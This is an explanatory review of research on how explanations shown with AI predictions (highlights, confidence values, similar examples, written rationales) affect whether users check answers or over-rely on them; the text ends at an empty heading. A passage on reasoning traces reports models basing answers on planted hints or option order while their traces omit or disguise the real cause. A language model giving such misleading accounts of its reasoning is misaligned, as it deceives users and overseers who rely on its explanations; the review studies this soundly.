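# How explanations shown with AI predictions affect what users check and how far they rely on the AI

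## What an AI explanation is and when a user stops looking

Many AI systems show a reason beside each prediction. A search engine for medical papers highlights the sentences that led it to label an article as it did, and a fact-checking tool adds a short paragraph to its verdict. Broadly, an explanation is anything a system shows with a prediction to indicate why it made the prediction or why the user should believe it. Research on explainable AI grew partly from the hope that explanations would help people catch more of the AI's mistakes. An explanation can also have the opposite effect if the user finds it convincing and looks no further. Early stopping means ending the search for information while further checking would still be worth the time and effort.

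In *Understanding the Cognitive Influences of Interpretability Features*, Qu, Arguello and Wang (2023) tested a small version of this choice. Each of their 30 participants saw the titles and abstracts of a series of biomedical articles. Each article came with a medical subject assigned by human experts, such as COVID-19, and a narrower topic predicted by a classifier, such as surgery. Participants decided whether the article belonged to the predicted topic. For half of the articles, they had only the text and a short definition of the topic. For the other half, they also saw a coloured bar showing the classifier's confidence and a button that highlighted the sentences that most influenced its prediction. Half of the predicted topics were wrong, but participants were not told this.

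One article carried the label "surgery" under COVID-19. A participant who was working without highlights could not reject the label with confidence until the abstract turned out to be about teaching surgeons online during the pandemic. Surgical vocabulary probably ran all through that abstract. Highlights would have led straight to it, and a hurried reader might have stopped there and agreed. (Over the whole experiment, the highlights and confidence values made no significant difference to accuracy.)

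The classifier was a logistic regression, a simple model that adds up a weight for each word and turns the total into a probability. That probability was the confidence value. To produce the highlights, the researchers ran the same classifier on each sentence alone, subtracted 0.5 from the sentence's probability, divided the result by 0.5, and set anything below zero to zero. A sentence with a probability of 0.8 got an intensity of 0.6, and a sentence at 0.5 or below had no highlight. Since the model counts words regardless of context, a sentence about plans for future research can be highlighted as strongly as one that states the main finding.

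### Kinds of explanation

Highlights like these are feature-based explanations, which mark the parts of the input that most influenced the prediction. Other explanations are produced quite differently.

| Explanation | What the user sees | How the system produces it |
|---|---|---|
| Feature-based explanation | Marked words, image regions or data fields | Software alters parts of the input and measures how far the prediction moves, or derives each part's influence from the model's internal values |
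| Confidence value | A percentage or a coloured bar | The model outputs a probability along with its prediction |
| Similar examples | Other cases that resemble this one | A search finds the closest cases in a stored collection |
| Written rationale | A few ordinary sentences | A language model writes them before, after or together with the answer |
| Reasoning trace | Intermediate steps | A language model writes the steps first and then continues to an answer |
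| Sources | Links or passages from outside the model | A search engine retrieves text that bears on the question or the answer |

Similar examples are the least familiar of these types of explanation outside research. *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making* (Lai, Chen and colleagues, 2021) describes a tool that pathologists use to search for similar images when diagnosing prostate cancer. In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023), participants made better decisions with similar examples than with feature-based explanations.

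Confidence values, which look the most straightforward, are informative only if someone has calibrated them, so that about nine in ten predictions marked 90% turn out right. An uncalibrated value adds "persuasive precision without dependable information", according to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026).

### A reason for the answer and an account of the model

A written rationale can be a good argument for an answer and still misdescribe how the model reached it. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, distinguishes plausibility, which is how coherent and convincing an explanation looks to a person, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the computation behind the prediction. In one common design, the model first predicts an answer and is then given that answer when it writes the rationale, so the rationale may be a justification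 after the fact.

A reasoning trace can leave out what determined the model's answer, although it looks safer than an explanation written afterwards because its steps come before the answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews experiments in which researchers planted a hint in the question, and models frequently based their answer on the hint without mentioning it in the trace. It also reviews more recent work in which models went on producing reasoning long after the answer was fixed. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey, adds cases in which reordering multiple-choice options changed the answer, while the trace gave a logical-sounding argument that hid the real cause. Researchers mostly cannot compare a trace directly with the model's computation. In Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), the developers of the language model Claude wrote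 that they did not understand how models do most of the things they do.

How much an explanation's faithfulness to the model matters depends on what the user wants to know. An engineer who needs to predict where a model will fail next needs a faithful explanation. A reader who wants to know whether one answer is right can do without one, because even a rationale that misdescribes the model may point to a fact the reader can look up. A faithful explanation may not even help that reader. Qu and colleagues cite a system for detecting fake reviews in which the word "Chicago" strongly predicted that a review was fake. Highlighting "Chicago" correctly shows what moved the prediction but gives the reader no obvious reason to accept or doubt it. This reader needs verifiability, the extent to which an explanation lets the user establish whether the prediction is correct.

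### The standard experiment

Most of the evidence on these questions comes from one kind of experiment. The survey by Lai and colleagues covers more than 100 papers, with tasks that include predicting whether a defendant will reoffend, interpreting chest x-rays, answering law-school admission questions and estimating the number of jellybeans in a picture. The design is much the same throughout. A participant works through a series of cases, and for each one sees an AI's prediction, which they may follow or ignore. Some of the predictions are wrong. Some participants also see an explanation. The researchers then score the final decisions against the known answers.

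A prediction sways people by itself, so it is useful to compare participants who see only the prediction with participants who also see an explanation. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) separates the influence of the prediction from that of the explanation within a single decision, by revealing the information in stages. Warren, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, studied fact-checking. They varied whether the AI's verdict was correct, whether its stated certainty was high or low, and whether participants saw an explanation of the verdict, an explanation of the uncertainty or no explanation. Participants could also choose to "do more research", which a plain yes-or-no task doesn't allow, so their decisions to keep looking could be observed directly.

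Reliance is acting on the AI's prediction. It is behaviour, unlike trust, which is an attitude; a person may distrust a system and use it all the same for want of an alternative. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, give the basic definitions:

- over-reliance is following the AI when it is wrong;
- under-reliance is rejecting the AI when it is right;
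- appropriate reliance is following the AI when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong.

Suppose a reader judges twelve medical articles, six with correct AI labels and six with incorrect ones, and accepts five of the correct labels and three of the incorrect ones. The reader has under-relied on the AI once, over-relied three times and relied appropriately in the other eight cases. This count doesn't show whether the AI caused the three over-reliance errors, since the reader might have made the same mistakes alone. Researchers have devised finer measures for that reason.

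The way these experiments are usually set up limits what they can show about everyday use. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance. Twenty recruited lay people or crowd workers, and seven used a simulated AI. In twenty, participants decided first, then saw the AI's advice and could revise their decision. That order lets researchers observe whether the advice changed anyone's mind. But participants have then already studied the case when the AI's answer appears, whereas someone who asks a chatbot a question usually sees the answer first. Such experiments may therefore understate how often an explanation leads people to stop looking early.

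### When checking pays

A user with a prediction and an explanation on the screen can accept the prediction or look further. Vasconcelos and colleagues treat this as a weighing of costs and benefits, in which people compare the effort of engaging with the task against what they stand to gain from it. In its simplest form the rule is to check further if the chance that the AI is wrong, times the gain from catching the error, exceeds the cost of checking. If b is the user's belief that the AI is right (as a probability), G the gain and c the cost, the user checks when

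(1 − b) × G > c

Suppose a correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one earns nothing. Checking deducts 1 point and always reveals the truth. The user believes the AI is right 80% of the time, so they expect checking to add 0.2 × 10 = 2 points on average, which is more than the 1 point deducted. The user therefore checks every case, always ends up with the correct answer, and nets 9 points per case.

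If a persuasive explanation then raises the user's belief that the AI is right to 95%, the expected gain from checking falls to 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 points, and the user stops checking. This is reasonable given that belief, since the user expects 9.5 points from accepting the prediction and 9 from checking it. But if the AI is still right only 80% of the time, accepting yields an average of 8 points, so the explanation has lowered the user's average score by one point per case.

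Suppose, though, that the same explanation also makes checking easier, for instance by linking to the passage that settles the matter, so that checking takes only 0.2 points off the user's score instead of 1. The user still expects checking to gain only 0.5 points, but that is now enough to make it worthwhile. The user therefore keeps checking and earns 9.8 points, more than with no explanation, even though their belief that the AI is right is as inflated as before. They would now stop checking only once that belief passed 98%, rather than 90%.

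Stopping is a mistake here only because the user overestimates how often the AI is right when its explanation looks convincing. If the AI really were right in 95% of those cases, the user would score 9.5 points by stopping and would be right to stop. *The Checking Problem* (2026), on AI tools for regulated firms, gives a practical example. When a tool gave no confidence signal, reviewers had no basis for checking less than all of its output. Requiring the tool to cite sources and state its confidence cut the share that needed review to 49%, and errors stayed within the permitted limit in 17 of 20 configurations.

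Outside the example, a check may miss the error, and one that catches only half of the errors is worth half as much. Users also usually decide repeatedly whether to keep looking. In *Conversational Decision Support for Information Search Under Uncertainty* (Quan and Chin, 2026), participants started with 120 points, lost 3 for each piece of information they uncovered about two options, and gained 50 for choosing the better option. In one arrangement, moderately useful information came first, followed by less useful information and then the most valuable pieces, so anyone who stopped during the less useful part missed the best information. A person can judge reasonably at each step whether to continue and still stop too soon if the last few items are a poor guide to the next.

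Three older terms describe stopping early. Satisficing, Herbert Simon's term, means putting in only enough effort to get a good-enough result, which can be a good policy. The other two terms name errors. Premature closure is a clinician's acceptance of a diagnosis before verifying it. Surveys cited by Vasconcelos and colleagues attribute about three-quarters of diagnostic errors to cognitive failings, of which premature closure is one. Automation bias is the tendency to favour an automated suggestion and disregard contrary information from other sources, even when that information is correct.

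### Belief and cost

Trattner (2026), in *Verification Learning Theory*, builds belief and cost into a formal model of people who judge claims with an AI assistant. Where the task leaves checking optional, the probability that a person checks the evidence falls as the assistant seems more reliable and as the check takes more effort. It rises with the person's confidence in their own judgment. The model also specifies how the belief develops:

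perceived reliability = (κ × ρ₀ + m) / (κ + n)

Here ρ₀ is the reliability the user has been told to expect, κ is the weight the user gives that statement, measured in observed verdicts, and m is how many of the n verdicts seen so far were correct. If a user is told to expect 80%, gives that statement the weight of ten verdicts and then sees ten correct verdicts in a row, the perceived reliability rises to (8 + 10) / 20, or 90%. This is the threshold at which checking stopped being worthwhile in the example with a cost of 1 point. A good track record can therefore bring a user to that threshold before any explanation appears. Trattner has simulated the model but has not yet tested it on people.

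An explanation can therefore affect the user's belief, the effort of checking, or both, and it does not always make checking easier. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* points out that a longer reasoning trace adds reading time without giving the reader a way to test the answer. Even an aid that saves time can lead users to believe wrong answers. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) compared two aids for people verifying AI-generated answers against a document: passages that a search method retrieved from it, and explanations that a language model wrote. Both aids made people more efficient than the document alone, but with the written explanations, people relied more on the answers and were worse at detecting the incorrect ones.

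Much of the disagreement about explanations is over which of two effects is stronger. Researchers who expect explanations to expose errors argue that they make answers easier to check, while critics argue that they make users more likely to believe the AI. A third view is that the outcome depends on the task, because an explanation can make some answers much easier to check and others hardly any easier.

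## The case that explanations help people catch AI errors

People often know things about a task that never went into the model. Someone who can see the reasons for a prediction can check them against that knowledge and override the AI when the reasons are bad. This is the original argument for explainable AI, and Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) gave an influential version of it in *Why Should I Trust You?* In their example, a model predicts that a patient has the flu. The display lists sneezing and headache as evidence for flu, and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it. A doctor who saw only the prediction could just accept or reject it, but the list lets the doctor judge whether those symptoms point to flu in this patient.

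The same paper introduced LIME, a method that produces such lists for any classifier. To explain a prediction about a text, LIME makes many copies of the text with random words missing and records the classifier's output for each copy. It then fits a simple linear model to the results, and the words with the largest weights become the explanation. Formally, LIME looks for the simple model g that minimises

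L(f, g, π) + Ω(g)

Here f is the original classifier, L measures how badly g matches f on the altered copies, π gives more weight to copies closer to the original text, and Ω penalises complexity, for instance by capping the number of words. The formula reflects Ribeiro and colleagues' two conditions for a useful explanation. It must match the classifier's behaviour around the case being explained and be simple enough for a person to understand.

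One classifier sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "atheism" and labelled 94% of the test posts correctly. LIME explanations showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. A person who sees the explanation can tell that this pattern would not hold for texts from elsewhere, a problem the accuracy figure did not reveal.

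That is a good reason not to deploy the classifier. It is a weaker reason to reject any single label, because almost every post in this collection that contained "Posting" did belong to the atheism class, so a label could be right even when the classifier chose it for a bad reason. Much of the early evidence for explanations concerned judgments about whole models, which are easier than catching a single wrong prediction. In one of the experiments by Ribeiro and colleagues, for example, non-experts used LIME to pick which of two classifiers would work better on new data.

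### What the argument assumes

An explanation can expose a wrong answer only if the user reads the explanation, knows enough about the task to judge it, and finds something wrong with it.

Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, gave a formal account of why the user's knowledge matters. Let f(X) be the correct answer for a case X, and g(X) the model's prediction. The model's error is then

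z(X) = 1 if f(X) ≠ g(X), and 0 otherwise

Most explanation methods use only information from the model. Their explanations can show a person how the model behaves, but they contain no separate information about the correct answers, so the person has to supply it. Chen and colleagues prove that, without some assumption about what the person already knows about the task, such explanations cannot improve anyone's ability to tell when the model is wrong.

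Suppose a model predicts that an elderly defendant will reoffend, and the explanation marks the defendant's age as a reason. This gives a user grounds to object only if the user already believes that older people rarely reoffend. If that belief is mistaken, the user will reject good predictions. The proof applies only to explanations that come from the model alone. It may not apply to similar examples displayed with their correct answers, because those answers give information about f.

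Chen and colleagues also ran experiments with simulated AI output so they could control how far participants' knowledge applied. Participants agreed with the predictions more often when they could not use the knowledge they would normally have used, and also when an explanation matched their intuitions. The experiments do not test the proof directly, as the researchers point out, but they suggest that people who cannot judge an explanation tend to agree with the AI.

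Even a knowledgeable and attentive user can use explanations to catch errors only if the explanations for wrong predictions look wrong. But an explanation can show sensible-looking grounds for a wrong prediction, such as surgical terms for the label "surgery", or odd-looking grounds for a right one, such as the word "Chicago" for labeling a review fake.

### Factory workers and radiologists

Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024) provide some of the best experimental support for the argument in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*. They recruited people who did the task professionally, whereas much of the earlier research had used lay participants or simplified tasks.

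In the first experiment, 48 workers at a Siemens factory in Switzerland, with almost 14 years' experience on average, inspected 200 images of circuit boards and approved or rejected each one. In the second, 113 radiologists in the United States looked for lung lesions in 50 chest x-rays. All participants saw an AI system's score from 0 to 100, with low scores indicating a likely defect or lesion. The researchers randomly assigned some participants to also see a heatmap, a feature-based explanation that coloured the suspicious regions of the image. The others saw only the score, which made the system a "black box". Both groups saw identical scores, so the comparison isolates the effect of the heatmap.

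| Outcome | Workers, score only | Workers, score and heatmap | Radiologists, score only | Radiologists, score and heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Defects or lesions found | 82.0% | 93.0% | 90.4% | 90.4% |
| Correct AI predictions followed | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Wrong AI predictions overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | 57.7% | 50.8% |

Balanced accuracy is the average of two rates: the share of faultless images that a participant passed, and the share of images with a defect or lesion that they flagged. Plain accuracy would have been misleading, because 86% of the images were faultless and passing every image would have scored 86%. The heatmaps raised balanced accuracy by 7.7 percentage points among the workers (95% confidence interval 3.3 to 12.0) and by 4.7 points among the radiologists (1.1 to 8.3). Workers took about 5 seconds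 per board and radiologists about 10 seconds per x-ray, with or without the heatmaps.

The factory result is what the argument predicts. Workers with heatmaps followed more of the AI's correct predictions and overruled more of its wrong ones, and nearly three-quarters of them outperformed the AI working alone. Radiologists with heatmaps also improved, but they did so by accepting more correct predictions. The heatmaps did not help them catch the AI's errors, and the share of wrong predictions they accepted rose slightly, from 42.3% to 49.2%. Senoner and colleagues give no significance test for that increase, which may be due to chance.

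The AI's accuracy figures imply that it was wrong on only about 5 of the 200 boards and 5 of the 50 x-rays. The overruling rates in each experiment therefore depend on a few images, and other images might have given a different result.

The argument applies best to domain experts because they have the knowledge to judge the AI's predictions. An experienced worker knows what a missing component looks like, and a heatmap shows where to look for it. When Senoner and colleagues repeated the factory task with online crowd workers, the heatmaps raised balanced accuracy by 6.3 points and the share of defects found by 11.3 points. This was close to the gain among the professionals, although the researchers had expected people without that background to benefit less.

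Expertise may therefore matter less here than how easy the answer is to check. Senoner and colleagues report that both groups in the factory experiment also had a reference picture of a faultless board. With a heatmap, even a newcomer could compare the marked spot with the same spot in that picture. A radiologist looking at a faint shadow has nothing so decisive to compare it with, which could explain why the heatmaps did not make the AI's errors easier for radiologists to spot.

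### The average over many experiments

Gains as large as those in the factory are unusual. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) pooled 33 studies of explainable AI (XAI) from 27 articles. All the studies used classification tasks and compared separate groups of participants. Haag expressed each result as a standardised mean difference, the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation of individual scores.

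People who had an AI with explanations did better than people who had no AI, by a pooled 0.52 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.28 to 0.76), but only 0.09 standard deviations better (0.01 to 0.16) than people who had an AI without explanations. If individual scores had a standard deviation of 10 points, the smaller difference would be just under 1 point. The effects that Senoner and colleagues measured come to roughly 1.0 standard deviation for the factory workers and 0.5 for the radiologists.

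Only a comparison with unexplained AI can show the effect of explanations. A hospital that compared doctors using an explained system with unaided doctors might credit the explanations for a large improvement that came mostly from the predictions. The review *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* reports that results favoured AI in 76 of 87 studies comparing people working with and without it, whereas explanations and displays of uncertainty had both good and bad effects.

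Even 0.09 may be too high. Haag rated each study's risk of bias using a standard set of questions about, for example, random assignment and selective reporting. In the comparison with unexplained AI, the average effect was 0.28 in studies with a high risk of bias, 0.11 in those that raised some concerns, and 0.05 in those with a low risk. The low-risk average was not significantly different from zero. Without the high-risk studies, the pooled effect fell to 0.07 and was no longer statistically significant.

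The type of explanation made no significant difference. The effect was 0.11 for feature-based explanations, 0.07 for examples, and −0.02 for counterfactuals, which describe a change to the input that would have changed the prediction. Some of the "unexplained" systems displayed a confidence score, which is itself an explanation in the broad sense, so the comparison could understate the benefit of explanations.

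These results are close to those of a much smaller, earlier meta-analysis, *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022), which covered nine articles. AI with explanations had an advantage of 0.59 over no AI and 0.07 over AI without explanations, but the confidence interval for the second figure ran from −0.15 to 0.30, so explanations might have helped or harmed. One of the nine articles, *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020), found that AI predictions tended to help participants but explanations added no specific benefit. The experiments Haag added made the estimate more precise but hardly changed it.

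Both averages are based on overall accuracy, so they don't show whether explanations help people catch errors. An explanation may make users accept more of the AI's predictions, whether right or wrong. If the AI is usually right and more accurate than the users, their accuracy will rise even though they catch fewer of its mistakes. The radiologists' results fit that pattern. Schemmer and colleagues read their nine articles individually and found evidence in several that explanations increased acceptance of the AI's advice, but only one contained evidence that explanations helped people tell good advice from bad. In that experiment, by Buçinca and colleagues, participants judged the fat content of meals from photographs. Examples helped them identify the AI's wrong predictions, but they preferred and trusted explanations in the form of rules.

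### How people spot an unreliable prediction

The averages also don't show what people think when they override an AI. For *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, researchers asked 26 people to think aloud while they used explanations. Half judged whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, and half guessed a person's profession from an online biography. Each participant judged 16 cases alone, then saw the same cases with an AI's predictions, of which 10 were right and 6 wrong. Eight cases came with feature-based explanations. The other eight each came with two similar examples, which showed both the AI's prediction and the correct answer.

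Participants overrode the AI for three kinds of reason. Some had a strong view of the answer before they considered the explanation. One ignored the AI's prediction about a truck driver because they believed that drivers who haul private goods are well paid. Others disagreed with the AI's reasons, for instance because they thought the explanation gave a person's age too little weight. Ribeiro and colleagues had this second process in mind. Others saw signs that the AI was unreliable on that kind of case, most obviously when it had misjudged the similar examples too.

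When the explanations were similar examples, participants were right in about 71% of cases on both the income and profession tasks, compared with about 60% when they worked alone and 62.5% for the AI. This is complementary performance, in which a person and an AI together do better than either does alone. When the explanations were feature-based, participants were right in 60.6% of cases on incomes and 64.4% on professions, and neither result was significantly better than working alone.

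The difference was clearest when the AI was wrong. Across both tasks, participants saw 78 wrong predictions with each type of explanation. In the cases with feature-based explanations, they had answered correctly 31 times when working alone, but did so only 16 times with the AI. In the cases with similar examples, the number fell from 38 to 34. So even similar examples did not help people avoid more errors than they would have without the AI. They let people benefit from the AI's correct predictions while losing little of their own ability to get the other cases right.

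Participants caught the AI's errors far more often when it had visibly misjudged both of the similar examples as well. This happened in 23 of the 78 encounters with a wrong prediction, and participants gave the right answer in 20 of them. They did so in only 5 of the 22 encounters where the AI had misjudged one example, and in 9 of the 33 where it had judged both correctly. No correct prediction came with two misjudged examples, so this warning never gave a false alarm. But it was absent from more than two-thirds of the AI's errors, which seriously limits the argument that explanations help people catch them.

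Feature-based explanations gave weaker signals. An attentive user might notice that the evidence for and against a prediction was almost evenly balanced, but few participants did. A few also abandoned a correct answer that the AI shared because they disagreed with the weight its explanation gave to a feature. Participants were also poor judges of which type of explanation helped them more. Eleven of the 26 preferred feature-based explanations, but seven of those eleven had made better decisions when shown similar examples.

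The study was small, and most of its participants had experience with machine learning. It also had no condition in which people saw the prediction without an explanation, so the prediction itself may have caused part of the drop in accuracy with feature-based explanations.

### Reading and testing the explanation

Thinking aloud also makes people pay attention. Participants had to talk about what was on the screen, and the researchers acknowledge that people may engage less with explanations when nobody is listening. Even so, in ten cases on the profession task, a participant who had answered correctly on their own switched to the AI's wrong answer after seeing a feature-based explanation. In four of those cases, the participant had disagreed with the explanation, for example because the highlighted words seemed meaningless, but followed the AI anyway.

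Opponents of the error-catching argument first question its premise that users read an explanation and test it against what they know. A user who is busy or unsure may do neither, and may take the presence of an explanation as a sign that the AI is reliable. Ribeiro and colleagues cited evidence that explanations make people more willing to accept film recommendations, and counted this in favour of explanations. This effect is a drawback if it applies equally to wrong answers, as Bansal and colleagues reported in 2021.

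## The case that explanations make people accept answers unchecked

Users can see at a glance that a system has given an explanation, but judging the explanation takes knowledge and effort. Jakubik, Schöffer and colleagues (2022) write in *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* that users may treat explanations as a general sign of the AI's competence and follow its advice without vetting it.

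If that is right, an explanation with nothing in it should persuade people almost as well as a real one.

### Empty explanations

The idea of testing this comes from social psychology. Ellen Langer and colleagues had a researcher ask to go ahead of people at a library photocopier. When the researcher had only five pages to copy, 60% of people agreed when given no reason, and 94% agreed when the researcher claimed to be in a rush. But 93% also agreed when the reason was "because I have to make copies", which added no information to the request.

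Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, applied the idea to a mock-up of a diet app. They asked 30 people, in three groups of ten, to plan meals for a mother who wanted to lose weight and liked salad least of all foods. The app recommended a salad for lunch. One group saw no explanations. Another saw real ones, which described what the app calculated and how certain it was. The third saw "placebic" explanations, which have the form of a reason but give no information, such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm".

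| Outcome (out of 10 people) | No explanation | Empty explanation | Real explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed that they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations | 2 | 9 | 10 |
| Chose the salad | 0 | 4 | 4 |

Eight of the ten people shown empty explanations agreed that the explanations' scope and content were "just right", as did eight of the ten shown real ones.

With ten people per group and no significance tests, the results from Eiband and colleagues can only suggest an effect. The salad was also not clearly a mistake, since the mother was willing to eat it if the alternatives would set back her diet. The empty text still included a promise that users would get the best result from the recommended meal because the algorithm had calculated it, and some of the effect may have come from that promise.

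Later experiments used explanations whose content was irrelevant. Jakubik and colleagues cite one in which people followed an AI's advice significantly more often when it came with examples or marked features, even if the content was random. *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) tested rationales written by a language model. Participants judged how large a prediction model's error was. All of them saw the input data and how much each input had influenced the prediction. Some also saw a written rationale for the case, and others saw one written for a different case. Accuracy was 45.0% with no rationale, 47.9% with the right one and 45.8% with the wrong one, and these differences were not significant. The right rationale made people more confident. The wrong one seemed to as well, but that increase just missed significance (p = 0.051).

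Other results go against the argument. In Spillner, Ringe and colleagues' *My, my, how can I resist you?*, participants guessed whether Eurovision songs had been winners or losers. Fewer people followed the AI when it gave plausible but bogus explanations than when it gave none. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) describes a study in which empty explanations increased trust only if people believed a human had written them. It also reports that people solving chess puzzles did better on tests after explanations they could act on than after empty ones. So people do use the content of an explanation, at least when they are trying to learn something. Empty explanations can make people more trusting or confident, but the evidence that they change decisions is mixed.

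### Length, fluency and the feeling of understanding

A real explanation can also persuade through features that have little to do with whether it is correct, such as its length. *Principles of Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2021) warns that more explanatory material may make a system feel more trustworthy without improving people's understanding or performance.

Another reason people accept answers unchecked is that the explanations are fluent. When a person writes a clear, well-ordered justification, it is some evidence that they know the subject, because such a text is hard to write without knowledge. It is therefore reasonable for readers to learn to treat fluency as a sign of expertise. But a language model can write equally fluent justifications for right and wrong answers, so this habit misleads people when they apply it to AI.

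The last step in the argument is the illusion of explanatory depth, people's tendency to think they understand how something works better than they do. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil described it in 2002. Their participants felt they knew how bicycles and zippers worked until they had to explain the mechanism in detail, and then their confidence fell sharply, according to *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026).

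Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, found the same illusion with AI explanations. They gave non-technical users (40 in moderated sessions and 107 crowd workers) feature-based explanations of individual predictions and observed how they formed a picture of the whole model. Participants' sense of understanding fell when the researchers tested it. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of user studies, concludes more generally that people feel they understand less after having to apply their understanding. In ordinary use nobody tests people this way, so they continue to feel that they understand the model.

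People can also feel that they understand how an AI reached its answer after reading an explanation that played no part in producing it. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), participants rated how well different texts helped them understand how an AI had reached its answer. They gave the lowest ratings to reasoning traces and the highest to arguments for the answer that were generated separately, after the AI had answered. The more an explanation convinced people that the answer was correct, the worse they were at detecting wrong answers.

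These effects all make the user more confident that the AI is right, but they don't change how much effort checking takes. By the rule for when checking is worth the effort, such a user should check less. Most of the experiments on this argument measured only people's final decisions, so they don't show whether people who see explanations actually gather less information.

### Beer reviews, book reviews and law-school questions

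*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020; final version 2021) reported an early large experiment on those decisions. It was motivated by a weakness in earlier research. Several studies had found that explanations improved people's accuracy, but in all of those that Bansal and colleagues reviewed, the AI was more accurate alone than with a person. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people working alone were right 51% of the time, the AI alone 87%, and people with the AI's help 75%. In a study like that, anything that makes people defer to the AI will raise their accuracy, but using the AI alone would raise accuracy further.

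Bansal and colleagues therefore chose cases on which the AI was about as accurate as people. Some crowd workers judged whether 50 beer reviews or 50 book reviews were positive or negative, with an AI that was correct on about 84% of them. Others answered 20 questions from the American law-school admission test, with an AI that was correct on about 65%. The researchers recruited 1,626 people, and about 100 completed each version of each task.

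Some people worked alone, others saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and the rest saw both of these and an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation was highlighted words or phrases that either LIME or a human expert had selected. For the law-school questions, it was a short argument written by an expert. Some groups saw an explanation only for the AI's answer, and some also saw one for its second choice. An "adaptive" version explained the second choice only when the AI's confidence was low.

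On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time. Accuracy was 89% for those who saw the AI's answer and confidence, and 88% for those who also saw highlights supporting that answer. On all three tasks, people with AI help were more accurate than either the AI or unaided people. But no type of explanation was significantly better than showing the AI's answer and confidence alone.

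The average concealed two opposite effects. On the beer reviews and law-school questions, an explanation of the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. This happened although participants learned after every case whether they had answered correctly, and although the bonus for high accuracy on the reviews was out of reach for anyone who simply copied the AI. (On the book reviews, people with highlights did somewhat better even when the AI was wrong.)

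Bansal and colleagues suggest that highlighting part of a text may lead people to overlook the rest. If a review opens with praise and ends in disappointment, and the display highlights only the opening, a reader can easily stop there and miss the ending. In their pilot study, highlighting evidence for both answers made people less likely to follow wrong advice, but it also reduced the benefit when the AI was right.

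People also valued explanations that did not make them more accurate. On the law-school questions, 63% of people who saw adaptive explanations rated the AI's assistance as useful, compared with 45% of those who saw only its confidence, but the two groups were about equally accurate.

The classifiers in these experiments predate today's chatbots, and the explanations were highlights or short arguments written by experts. The comparison group saw a well-calibrated confidence percentage with each answer, so the experiments measure what other explanations add to that percentage, not what they add to an answer shown alone.

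### Screening entries for an innovation prize

A more recent experiment, *The Narrative AI Advantage?* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), does make that comparison, with rationales written by a language model. It was conducted with MIT Solve, which runs annual competitions for projects with a social purpose. The 228 evaluators (72 experts and 156 volunteers from the wider community) screened 48 real entries to a health equity competition to decide which should advance to the next round. They worked with no AI help, with a recommendation to pass or reject the entry from GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, or with the recommendation and a written rationale. Each evaluator worked in two of these three conditions, chosen at random.

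Evaluators were 9 percentage points more likely to reject an entry when they had a recommendation from GPT-4, with or without a rationale. The rationale made no difference when GPT-4 recommended passing an entry or rejecting it on objective, factual criteria. When GPT-4 recommended rejecting an entry on subjective criteria, evaluators followed the recommendation 12 points more often if it came with a rationale. Experts were as susceptible as non-experts. According to a trade-press report by DHInsights (2026), a study of physicians and lay people diagnosing skin lesions found that explanations could do more harm than good.

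The extra agreement did not improve screening. The team's later paper, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), reports that across 3,002 decisions, evaluators did better with AI than without it, but those who saw rationales did no better than those who saw only recommendations. The paper attributes the evaluators' agreement to how persuasive the rationales were and how consistent they were across criteria, which fits the idea that people use coherence as a shortcut.

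A revised version goes further, finding that bare recommendations improved decisions but recommendations with rationales did not, according to *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026). Evaluators who saw rationales wrongly rejected more good entries and made fewer "productive overrides", in which a person correctly goes against a mistaken recommendation. The revised paper's explanation is that rationales work by "substituting persuasive text for independent verification".

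The versions agree that rationales increased compliance without improving quality. They disagree on whether people with rationales still did better than people with no AI, which makes that stronger claim less secure. According to *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a summary by the technology company Okoone, "wrong" was defined against the judgment of four experts, and a panel can misjudge an early-stage idea too.

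According to the same summary, evaluators agreed with GPT-4's recommendations about 75% of the time in both AI conditions, compared with 54% when they could not see them. Most of the increase in agreement therefore came from the recommendation itself, and the rationale mattered mainly for particular kinds of rejection.

However, Lane and colleagues recorded mouse clicks and found that evaluators who engaged more with a recommendation to reject on objective grounds were more likely to override it, especially if it came with a rationale. This suggests that some evaluators used the rationale to look for faults, as supporters of explanations would hope, though they may have clicked more because they already had doubts.

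### Trust and responsibility

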